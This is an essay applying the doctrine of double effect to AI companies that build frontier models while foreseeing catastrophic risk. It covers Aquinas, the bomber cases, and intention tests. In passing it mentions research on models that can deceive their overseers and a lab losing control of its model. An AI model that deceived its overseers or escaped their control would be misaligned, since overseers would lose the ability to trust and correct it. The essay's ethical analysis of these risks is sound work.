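# The Doctrine of Double Effect and Building Dangerous AI to Reduce Risk

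## The doctrine of double effect and the case for building dangerous AI

The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible even when causing it as a means to that end would not be. A harm is a means if the agent brings it about because the plan needs it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but does not need it for the plan to succeed. The doctrine developed in Catholic moral theology, and philosophers, doctors and judges now use it to discuss bombing in war, pain relief for the dying and killing in self-defence.

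The leaders of some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) say it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a harm of similar scale. They justify building it by saying they expect the danger to be greater if they leave the work to others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a safety-focused lab, meaning a company that builds frontier models (models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time) and gives reducing AI risk as a main reason for doing so. Its leaders foresee a grave harm they do not want, yet continue work that might cause it. Moral theologians have debated smaller cases of this kind for centuries.

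### Aquinas on self-defence

Most accounts of the doctrine begin with Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian. Augustine had taught centuries earlier that a private person may not kill an attacker to save himself. In an article of the *Summa Theologica* called *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, Aquinas argued that such a killing can be permissible. He wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker may save his own life and also kill the attacker. If he intends only to save his life, the act is not unlawful.

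Aquinas immediately qualified this by adding that a well-intentioned act becomes unlawful if it is out of proportion to its end, so a man who uses more violence than he needs does wrong even if he never wanted anyone dead. In the next article of the *Summa*, on killing by chance, he also required due care. He held that someone whose lawful occupation results in a death is guilty of it if he was careless, but not if he took due care.

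Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas was stating the modern doctrine. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan (1949), in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, traced the disagreement to the word "intend". If Aquinas used it only for a person's ultimate end, he was forbidding people to kill for the sake of killing, but a defender could still choose the attacker's death as a means of staying alive. Vicente Alonso, another Jesuit, defended that reading in a 1937 dissertation. Mangan thought it more reasonable to read "intend" as covering means too. His best evidence is that Aquinas lets public officers intend a death provided they refer it to the common good, and a death that serves the common good is a means. The modern rule against harmful means depends on this wider sense of "intend", whether or not Aquinas used the word that way.

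### Mangan's four conditions

Early theologians brought up double effect only when some particular problem called for it. Later manuals of moral theology gave it a section of its own, and Mangan's article contains a formulation that philosophers still use. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four things are true together:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
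2. The agent intends the good effect and not the evil one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the evil one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect.

The rule about intention and the rule about means overlap, since anyone who needs a harm as a means will normally intend it. They differ when someone wants a harm that the plan does not need. A pilot who destroys an arms factory and hopes, out of hatred, that the neighbours die too has broken only the rule about intention, because their deaths do not help the raid succeed. The last condition, proportionality, requires the good effect to be weighty enough to justify accepting the bad one.

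Other writers state two demands that Mangan's list leaves implicit. F. J. Connell's entry in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, *Double Effect, Principle of*, says that an agent who could attain the good effect without the bad one should do so. This is the necessity condition, which requires that no less harmful option would achieve the good effect about as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, plausible versions also require agents to minimise the harm they foresee, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that they must do so even if that requires some sacrifice from them. The necessity condition applies to the agent's choice of plan, while the duty to minimise harm also applies to how he carries it out.

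Mangan treated the principle as a guide to prudent judgment rather than a formula. He said that untrained people were liable to misuse it, and admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions. His own cases were traditional ones, such as the biblical soldier Eleazar, who crept under a war elephant to kill it, knowing it would fall on him. Frontier AI is much less like the cases in the manuals of moral theology.

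### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with two pilots. The terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both pilots kill the same number of people and are equally certain beforehand that they will. Many people still judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act rightly.

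If the civilians had all left the night before, the tactical bomber would still destroy the target and would be glad the streets were empty. The terror bomber's raid would fail, because it depends on killing civilians to frighten the enemy. When the civilians are there, both raids kill the same number of people, but the deaths are a means for the terror bomber and a side effect for the tactical bomber.

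Even in the most familiar illustration of double effect, the distinction between means and side effects only partly settles whether the tactical bomber acts permissibly. A target of slight military value would not justify a thousand deaths. Nor would a valuable one, if the pilot could hit it equally well when the streets were empty. The rules of customary humanitarian law listed by the International Committee of the Red Cross go further, and require armies to take all feasible precautions and to give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the philosophers' example leaves out any duty to warn.

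### The absolute and the secular version

In traditional Catholic use, causing an innocent person's death as a means is absolutely prohibited, no matter how many lives it would save. The proportionality condition applies only to harms already judged to be side effects, so the terror bomber cannot justify the raid by how much sooner it would end the war.

The secular version is looser. It holds that causing a harm as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a side effect, but not always wrong. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended a version in which harm that comes to people because the agent deliberately involves them in a plan requires more offsetting benefit than harm that reaches them indirectly. For example, a military gain just large enough to justify ten deaths as a side effect would not justify ten deaths as a means, but a much larger gain might.

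The choice of version matters if an AI company's plan turns out to use grave harm to innocent people as a means. The absolute version would forbid the plan, whatever good the company expected it to do. The secular version would allow it if the expected good were large enough, though it would require more good than if the harm were a side effect. The secular version is more useful in a dispute where both sides argue about quantities of risk, but it is also easier to abuse, because an optimistic enough estimate of the benefit can meet any threshold.

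### Three misreadings

The doctrine never excuses a harm merely because it was foreseen and not intended, though thinking that it does is the most common mistake about it. A doctor may give a dying patient a drug to relieve severe pain while foreseeing that it may hasten death. (Specialists in palliative care say that properly used opioids rarely do this, so the textbook example rests on a medical error.) But a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even though the intention is also to relieve pain. The cases differ in the proportion between the good and the harm, and in whether a milder treatment is available.

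This matters for AI because no company intends a catastrophe. The heads of the most reckless and the most careful developers could both truthfully say so, so saying it cannot show that any one company is in the right.

People also confuse the doctrine with the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. The doctrine distinguishes intended harm from harm that is a side effect, and either kind can be caused or allowed. Someone can deliberately let a person die to get an inheritance, or kill a person as an unwanted side effect. A lab that builds frontier models helps cause whatever danger those models bring, while a lab that stays out allows any danger from other companies that it could have checked. Philosophers disagree about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, and the doctrine of double effect doesn't settle that question.

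Intending a harm is not wrong in itself, though the doctrine can also be misread as saying it is. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and dentists probe a tooth to find out where it hurts. Both cause harm as a means, with regret, and nobody objects. So anyone who objects that a company uses something harmful as a means also has to say what the harm is, how grave it is, and who bears it.

### The labs' argument

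The argument for building dangerous AI predates Anthropic. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November, in an email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI, which both men helped to found, announced its plans in December. In another email in the archives, Greg Brockman, also a founder, hoped to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning" rather than any one company.

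Altman's email was mainly about who would build AI first, while Anthropic's 2026 statements are mainly about how the builder behaves. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the company occupies "a peculiar position" because it develops AI while believing that AI might be among the most dangerous technologies in human history. They call this a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

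Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whether or not this lab builds it.
2. A careful builder at the frontier lowers the total risk of catastrophe.
3. Therefore the lab is justified in building.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has strongly defended the claim that AI is coming anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". By powerful AI he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Only the claim that it is infeasible supports the first step of the argument. He considers a pause undesirable because he thinks AI will bring great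 benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and it can be built safely. Someone could agree with all of this and still think a pause is feasible.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow down, and that companies and governments should coordinate to bring this about. If they can coordinate, the date at which powerful AI arrives depends on human choices, and "coming anyway" means only that one lab's withdrawal would not prevent it. In a reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes what companies find it profitable to build. Karpf may well be right about what whole societies can do, but a single company might still change little by leaving.

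The claim that a careful builder lowers the total risk needs a point of comparison. Amodei uses the risk there would be if Anthropic did not exist. The abstention baseline, which is the probability of catastrophe if the lab did not build frontier models, is slightly more exact, because a company could exist and do safety research without building any. Amodei expects Anthropic to bring the risk below that level chiefly through a race to the top, in which a responsible lab at the frontier leads its rivals to adopt safer practices. He grants that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So the second step of the argument is the claim that the lab removes more risk than it adds.

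Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because neither is a moral claim. Getting from "our building lowers the risk" to "we may build" requires a further principle, such as that people may build a dangerous thing whenever their building it leaves the world in less danger. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, will accept that or something close to it. Defenders of double effect will not accept it as it stands. A terror bomber might shorten a war and save lives on balance, but they would still say the raid was wrong, or at least that it needed a far better justification than the net number of lives saved. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the same inference for a different reason, writing that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be insufficient for the moment.

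Anthropic's own writers have qualified the argument in two places. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Askell and colleagues think a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would develop AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. They attribute some of what the company does to competition and lack of time, but also write that the company takes full responsibility for its actions.

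### What insiders expect

The doctrine applies only if the agent foresees the harm, and people at these companies say they do. On 9 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act according to human goals and values) at Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning such systems and was not clearly on track to find one.

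Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. According to Maxwell, he also said that Anthropic understands the stakes and keeps racing because it fears that others would be less responsible. The labs themselves give this reason for building AI, which Coxon no longer accepts.

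An estimate like Hubinger's is one expert's judgment, with no record of past cases to base it on. His estimate of more than 10% also covers the danger from AI as a whole, whoever builds it, and some of that danger would remain if Anthropic closed. The moral question depends on how much the lab raises or lowers the danger, which he did not estimate. Amodei objects to treating AI development as a gamble with fixed odds, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI.

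Building dangerous AI also differs from the bombers' cases, because both bombers know for certain that civilians will die. Hubinger wrote of a chance that everyone will die, and gave only a lower bound for it. In the Catholic tradition, the theologian Peter Cataldo lists the certainty of the bad effect among the factors that bear on proportion. A lower probability makes the harm easier to justify, though a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is still an enormous harm to weigh against any good.

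### Where each condition bears on the argument

| Condition | Part of the labs' argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Good intention, no harmful means | A careful builder *lowers the risk* | The lab does not want the danger its models create, and its way of making the world safer does not depend on that danger |
| Proportionality | A careful builder lowers the *total* risk | The risk falls far enough below the abstention baseline to justify the risk the lab adds |
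| Necessity | Powerful AI is *coming anyway* | No less dangerous course would do about as well, including work for capability restraint (slowing or halting frontier development, especially by enforceable agreement) |
| Duty to minimise | A *careful* builder | The lab reduces the danger from its own models, even at some cost to itself |

The table has no row for Mangan's requirement that the action be good or indifferent in itself, because the labs' argument contains no premise about it. The argument's defenders assume the requirement is met. Training a model looks like ordinary engineering, and there is nothing wicked about writing code or buying and running chips. But Coxon, in the post announcing his resignation, described what the labs do as "gambling with our lives", and if he is right, it is hard to call the act indifferent.

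## Whether the danger is a means or a side effect

A safety-focused lab produces a highly capable model, earns revenue, gains influence over rivals and governments, and learns about how to make AI safe. It may also provoke rivals into moving faster. Some customers will misuse what it sells, and in the worst case people lose control of a system it built. To apply the doctrine of double effect, one has to determine whether each of these effects is an end, a means or a side effect in the lab's plan.

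The leaders say their end is to lower the risk of catastrophe below what it would be if they abstained. Whatever they think they need to reach that end is a means, including the models, the money and standing that the models bring, and safety research. If a lab privately had a different plan, different things would count as means and side effects.

### Three tests of what an agent intends

The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, proposes a "test of failure", under which agents intend an effect if they would regard the action as a failure without it. Suppose a teacher gives a bad essay a failing grade and is pleased that this will hurt the student. If the student isn't hurt, the teacher has still given the essay the grade it deserved, so any hurt would be a welcome side effect. By this test, the pilot who bombs a factory and hopes the neighbours die intends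 their deaths only if that hope is part of why he flies the raid.

Duff applies the failure test to what the agent believes when he acts, so the test still identifies means that turn out to be unnecessary. In one example, a swindler sends a woman a fraudulent begging letter, and she sees through it but sends him money anyway. Although he got the money without deceiving her, he intended to deceive her, because he thought he would get nothing unless she believed him. Likewise, a lab's means are whatever its leaders believe the plan requires, even if they are wrong.

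Roughley gives the opposite case in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*. A pilot bombs a munitions depot, knowing that children in a nearby school will die, and the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. The pilot had not planned on that, and Roughley thinks it would be absurd to condemn him for using the deaths as a means. Similarly, if an AI accident frightened governments into passing good laws, the accident would not become a means for a lab that had never counted on it.

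A second test is to imagine removing the effect while leaving everything else the same. If the agent would still act, the effect was probably a side effect. In *The possibility test for intentions*, Pruss (2020) discusses a related but stricter test used by the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez. Under that test, an effect is not part of the intention if it is logically possible for the action to succeed completely without it.

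In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) try to make the idea precise enough for a machine to apply. They start from a set of statements describing a situation in which a bad effect precedes a good one, then delete every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer comes about, the bad one was a means to it. They admit that this definition gives odd results when both effects involve the same object. That would be a serious flaw for an AI lab, because loss of control and safety findings both involve the model. Deleting every statement that mentions the model removes both, so the formula would count loss of control as a means to the findings. The test would work here only if it removed the harm but kept the model.

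The third test concerns the victims' role in the agent's plan. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) calls agency direct when harm comes to people at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose through their involvement. Agency is indirect when he intends nothing for them, or when what he intends for them does not contribute to their harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he needs civilians to be where his bombs fall, while the tactical bomber's is indirect because he needs nothing from the people who live beside the factory. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his purposes.

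### The effects of running a lab

The table applies the three tests to the plan that the labs' leaders have stated.

| Effect | Would the plan fail without it? | Would the lab still build if it could remove this effect? | Does the plan work by involving the victims? | Role in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable model | Yes | No | The model's existence alone has no victims | Means |
| Revenue and influence | Yes | No | It involves customers, rivals and officials, mostly without harming them | Means |
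| Safety findings | Partly, since influence on rivals might still lower the risk | Perhaps | Only if the lab learns from failures that hurt its users | Means |
| Faster rivals | No | Yes | It works through rivals, but the danger falls on everyone | Side effect |
| Misuse by customers | No | Yes | Not for outsiders, but sometimes for the customers themselves | Side effect |
| Loss of control | No, the plan fails if this happens | Yes | No | Side effect |

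All the grave harms come out as side effects, which is the result the labs' defenders need. The case is clearest for loss of control. Duff describes a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but is his only chance of survival. If he dies, the surgeon has failed, and his death is against her intention. A lab that lost control of its own model would likewise have failed at what it set out to do. (Whether the surgeon intends to impose the risk, as distinct from the death, is another matter.)

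Misuse is harder for the lab to defend. Duff distinguishes the effects people intend from a wider class they bring about intentionally, which includes side effects they expect and should have treated as reasons against acting. A gunsmith who sells a gun to a man he knows will use it in a crime doesn't intend the crime, since he would have made the same profit if the buyer had left the gun in a drawer. But he assists the crime intentionally and has to answer for it. A lab usually knows only that some of its many customers will do harm, not which ones, so its position is somewhat better than the gunsmith's.

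Duff allows that a person's role can limit what they must answer for. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl below the age of consent might argue that her job is to protect the girl's health, and that any offence the prescription makes easier is not her concern. A safety-focused lab can't easily make this argument, because it says reducing the risks of AI is its job.

Roughley objects to the phrase "merely foreseen" for a similar reason. Someone who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing she may get a hangover, accepts that risk as part of a "total package", which is more than predicting it. A lab that releases a model also chooses a package, one that includes the risk of misuse, so it cannot talk as if it had only predicted the misuse.

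Quinn's test adds a complication, because a customer can also be a victim. If someone falls ill from following a model's bad medical advice, he was harmed by using a product the lab wanted him to use, and his use served the lab's plan. That looks like direct agency. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, shows that the definition is too broad. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. The nephew deliberately involved his uncle in a way that led to harm, but nobody would compare him to a terror bomber. Quinn's own remedy is to count direct agency as worse only where the act would violate someone's rights anyway. Honestly selling a useful product to an adult who wants it normally would not violate anyone's rights, but selling it while hiding a known defect might.

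The lab may also want the money for its own sake. Duff discusses a man who sets out to return a lost wallet in the hope of a reward, learns that there is none, and returns it anyway. He must have had another sufficient reason, such as thinking that people should return lost property. Similarly, a lab that kept building after it stopped believing that its work lowered the risk would show that it had another sufficient reason, perhaps profit or ambition. The danger would still be a side effect, but profit is a far weaker reason to risk a catastrophe. So when Dario Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, he is partly describing what the company intends.

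### When the plan needs a dangerous capability

The plan needs a model whose capabilities make it dangerous. A researcher studying how a model might deceive its overseers needs a model that can deceive. Without one the study would fail, so by Duff's test the lab intends the capability. But the study doesn't need the model to deceive or harm anyone outside the laboratory. Similarly, a virologist may need to grow a live virus to make a vaccine, but she hopes nobody catches it from her.

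The comparison fails if the lab does its research on the public. Suppose it releases a model partly to learn how the model goes wrong in ordinary use. The lab may hope nothing serious goes wrong, and the release would not be a failure if nothing did. But it has involved its users as sources of evidence, and if this harms them, Quinn would call the agency direct. The lab would owe them a stronger justification than it owes bystanders, although telling them about the experiment and letting them refuse would remove much of the objection.

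Selling a dangerous capability is easier to defend under this condition. Companies will pay for a model that finds weaknesses in their software, and a thief can use the same skill to break in. The lab needs the skill and the sale but not the break-ins, since it would earn almost as much without them.

The hardest case is a lab that wants to convince governments that the danger is real. Seeing a working model may persuade officials whom years of written warnings have not. If the lab uses a controlled test to show officials what its model can do, the plan depends on both the capability and their alarm, but alarming someone with the truth is not a grave harm.

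But if leaders believed that only a real disaster, small enough to recover from, would make governments act, and built dangerous AI partly to cause one, their plan would depend on people getting hurt. They would not remove the harm if they could, and the plan would work by involving the victims, whose deaths would be meant to persuade governments to act. By all three tests, these leaders would be like the terror bomber. The labs' public argument does not include this step. A leader who merely expects an accident, and thinks some good might come of it, is closer to the teacher who is pleased that the grade will hurt.

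### The problem of closeness

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett constructed an excuse for the terror bomber that leaders who hoped for a disaster could also use. The bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders. If they all turned out to have been hiding in deep shelters, his plan would still have worked, so he can say that he intended only the appearance of death. The leaders could say that they needed officials only to believe that people had died.

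McMahan argues that if the doctrine accepts this narrow idea of a means, it will condemn almost nothing, since hardly any plan strictly requires a death. The obvious fix is to count whatever is very close to a person's aim as intended, but this would also rule out acts that defenders of the doctrine want to allow. For example, someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower may intend just to stop him, and followers of Aquinas accept that the death can be a side effect. Yet burning the attacker to death is about as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them look dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found a clear solution.

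Critics of the labs can raise the same problem. If a capability always brings danger, a lab can hardly intend the capability and claim not to intend the danger. Duff considers a man who cuts off someone's head to test a new guillotine and says he didn't intend to kill. That excuse is absurd, but someone can drink a bottle of whisky without intending the hangover, even if he is sure it will come. Duff first looks for the difference in logic, since some effects follow from the description of the act, as preventing a burial follows from hiding the corpse. He then suggests, though he admits he is unsure, that two effects are inseparable if nothing could stop the second once the first had happened.

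Duff's suggestion helps because "danger" can mean either the power to do harm or the harm itself. The power to do harm is inseparable from the capability. A model that can find a serious weakness in a bank's software can find it for a thief, so a lab that intends to build such a model intends to build something dangerous. But the model can have this capability without any theft taking place, because the lab may screen its customers, the model may refuse, or the bank may repair the weakness first. Defenders therefore reply that using something dangerous as a means is different from using harm as a means.

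The reply is weaker when less can prevent the catastrophe. If a lab built a system far more capable than people and knew of no way to control it, the catastrophe would begin to look as close to the capability as death is to the guillotine. The lab could still say that it didn't want the catastrophe, but it would be harder to describe it as a separate effect that something might prevent. Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence matters for this reason.

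Quinn avoids much of this trouble because he does not require the harm itself to be useful. The terror bomber needs his bombs to hit the civilians, so on Quinn's account he cannot excuse himself by saying that he needs them only to appear dead. A lab mostly keeps its defence, because its plan requires nothing from bystanders.

### Pressure on rivals

The race to the top relies on competition. Suppose a careful lab wins customers with a model that is safer and more capable than any other on sale. Fear of losing business can lead a rival to copy the lab's safety practices, hurry its own next model, or do both.

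The same pressure may lead rivals to copy the lab's safety practices and to hurry, but that doesn't make the hurry a means to the copying. The tactical bomber's raid likewise destroys its target and kills civilians, without the deaths being a means to the destruction. If rivals copied the safety practices without hurrying, the plan would go better than the lab had hoped. The hurry is therefore a side effect of the pressure under both the failure test and the removal test.

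The lab has more difficulty arguing that its own contribution to the speed of the field is a side effect. Duff discusses the case of Steane, who was trapped in Germany with his family when the Second World War broke out, and who made radio broadcasts for the Germans under threat. A British court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction. One can argue that the assistance was a side effect, because Steane needed only to make the broadcasts and would have made them just as readily if he had thought them useless to Germany. His critics answer that broadcasting for the enemy is itself a way of assisting the enemy, so the assistance is not a separate result of the broadcasts.

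A lab that releases the most capable model is in a similar position, because the release moves the frontier forward. If the lab's influence depends on being ahead, that advance is part of its plan and not a side effect. A lab that stayed slightly behind the leaders would avoid this difficulty, but Amodei says that a leading company pulls its rivals towards safety more strongly. A lab that leads in order to have this influence therefore intends some acceleration, even if it intends none by its rivals. Acceleration is not itself a death or an injury, so it belongs with the dangerous means, and how bad it is depends largely on how much the rivals speed up.

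### Acting because an effect will occur

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the division into means and side effects is incomplete. She distinguishes acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur. *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) describes the example she used to introduce this distinction. Hosts want to give a party to have fun, but they foresee a big mess that they would not be willing to clean up alone. They also foresee that their guests will feel indebted and help. They would not give the party without this help, so they give it partly because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

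Kamm used the distinction, which she calls the Doctrine of Triple Effect, to answer a puzzle from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Many people think turning it is permissible. In Thomson's version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one man. His death now seems to be a means of saving the five, but Thomson could not see how an extra bit of track could make the act wrong, and she argued for giving up the doctrine of double effect. Kamm answers that the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

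Some labs may reason like the hosts. Suppose a lab expects its models to create new dangers, expects governments to respond with stronger rules, and would not build if it thought they would do nothing. It builds because the response will come, but not necessarily in order to provoke one. The removal test wrongly counts the response as intended, because the lab would not build without it. Markoč (2016), in *It’s Not the Thought that Counts*, therefore treats tests of this kind as giving only a necessary condition for intending an effect. He also mentions a version that separates the cases better, based on whether the agent would try something else to bring the effect about. If governments stayed calm, a lab that intended to alarm them would look for another way to do it, while a lab that had only relied on their alarm would stop building.

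Not everyone accepts that agents can rely on an effect without intending it. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was nonsense to deny that one intends the means one has chosen. Markoč disagrees, suggesting that a doctor might give chemotherapy without intending the damage to the patient's organs, even if that damage were necessary to kill the cancer. Kamm's distinction is harmless when the hosts rely on a little embarrassment among their friends, but it would be alarming if a lab that relied on a disaster used it. The lab's leaders could count on people dying and still say they had not acted in order to kill them.

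### Why people disagree about what a lab intends

People may also classify an effect as a means or a side effect according to whether they approve of the lab. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested a general form of this idea on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of readers said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

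A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, participants rated the agent's blame for bad effects at 4.8 out of 6 on average, and his praise for good effects at 1.4. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful replications of the result, and the effect in the Many Labs 2 project was larger than in the original (a standardised difference of 1.75, against 1.45).

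If people call an effect intended because they already condemn it, they are applying the doctrine in reverse. They would judge a lab reckless or admirable first, and then describe the danger as its method or its regretted by-product to match. But the doctrine's defenders can point to Knobe's follow-up, *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, in which 63 people read the chairman's story. Among those who read the harmful version, 87% said that he harmed the environment "intentionally", but when Knobe asked another group whether harming it was his "intention", only 29% said yes. The doctrine concerns what the agent intends, and most people answered that question as its defenders would.

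Markoč thinks the original experiments are deeply flawed because "intentionally" can mean "knowingly" or "on purpose", and readers switch between the two meanings. Duff's gunsmith is a similar case, since he intentionally assists a crime without intending it.

The follow-up does not entirely remove the worry. Nobody who read the helpful version said that helping the environment was the chairman's intention, so the moral difference may still have had some effect, though in groups of about sixteen people 29% is only about five answers. In another experiment, Knobe avoided both words and asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to" increase profits. On a scale from −3 to +3, the sentence about harm averaged +0.6 and the one about help −1. The chairman is also a poor stand-in for the head of a safety-focused lab, because he says he does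 not care. Readers might be more forgiving of someone who cared and took precautions, but these experiments did not test that.

### Whether intention matters at all

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon would say that classifying the danger as a means or a side effect doesn't determine whether creating it is permissible. Thomson thought that a pilot deciding whether he may drop his bombs should look at the target and the people near it, and that it would be odd for him to examine his own intentions instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon holds that an intention to cause harm cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, though it can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning.

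Suppose two labs release identical models on the same day, with identical safeguards. The head of one hopes to make AI safer, while the head of the other secretly hopes for a disaster that will frighten governments. On Scanlon's view, either both releases are permissible or neither is, although the second executive is a much worse person. This view has practical appeal because a regulator can inspect a lab's safeguards but not what its head hopes for.

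Markoč agrees that intentions have no independent bearing on permissibility, but thinks the best-known arguments for this are flawed. These include the arguments that the doctrine confuses judging acts with judging people, that people can't choose their intentions, and that it is odd to consult one's intentions when deciding what to do. He thinks the strongest evidence is that every attempt to explain why intentions should matter has failed, though a better attempt could still succeed.

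Defenders can accept that judging a person differs from judging an act. The thesis *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* accepts this distinction and builds its argument on it. Defenders can also appeal to cases, such as McMahan's revised story of the uncle, in which the nephew sends his uncle out hoping that lightning will strike him and bring the nephew his inheritance. The request and the one-in-a-million risk are the same as before, but McMahan thinks the change of intention transforms the morality of what the nephew does. Scanlon's supporters can reply that the nephew is wicked but that asking someone to close a car window is still permissible.

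Defenders of the doctrine have a further argument about labs, because a lab's plan continues long after any one release. Leaders who needed a disaster would have a reason to weaken their safeguards until one happened, while leaders who feared a disaster would have a reason to strengthen them. Scanlon can accept this argument too, since it treats the intention as a sign of later wrongs. Quinn's reply gives the intention more weight, because people who died in a disaster that a lab wanted could complain that its leaders had treated their lives as available for teaching governments a lesson. The tactical bomber's victims have no such complaint against him.

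## Imposing a risk in order to lower a risk

Philosophers have mostly tested the doctrine of double effect on harms that are certain to happen, such as the deaths in the two bombing raids. The doctrine is harder to apply when a lab's leaders create a risk of catastrophe and say they are doing so to make catastrophe less likely.

### From certain harm to a chance of harm

In *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, T. A. Cavanaugh argues that Aquinas was writing about risk. On this reading, Aquinas asked whether a man may risk his attacker's life, while modern writers ask about actions that inevitably cause harm. Aquinas's account would therefore not cover a bomber who is sure that civilians will die, because he is not merely risking their deaths. A lab that risks harm would be closer than either pilot to the doctrine's original case. But the person endangered in Aquinas's case is an attacker,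 while most of the people whom AI endangers have nothing to do with building it.

The simplest way to extend the doctrine to risk is to keep its rules and discount the harm by its probability when judging proportion. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people would then count as much as one certain death. This may work for side effects, but it does not settle how to treat harmful means. Most people think it wrong to lead an unsuspecting man onto a trolley track to save five others. Nelkin and Rickless (2023), in *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, ask whether it makes a difference if the trolley has only a small to moderate chance of killing him. They first ask why it is generally wrong to risk harming people, and whether imposing a risk is itself a way of causing harm. They also argue that we should not expect the wrong to grow in proportion to the risk, so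 doubling someone's risk need not double the wrong.

A ban on using people in any way that might harm them would forbid too much. An employer who sends a courier across town uses him for her own purposes and slightly raises his chance of dying in traffic, yet nobody objects. So the ban has to weaken as the risk falls, but it is hard to say how quickly. A lab that learns from its users' bad experiences would want to be compared to the employer, but its critics will say it is closer to the person who leads a man onto the track.

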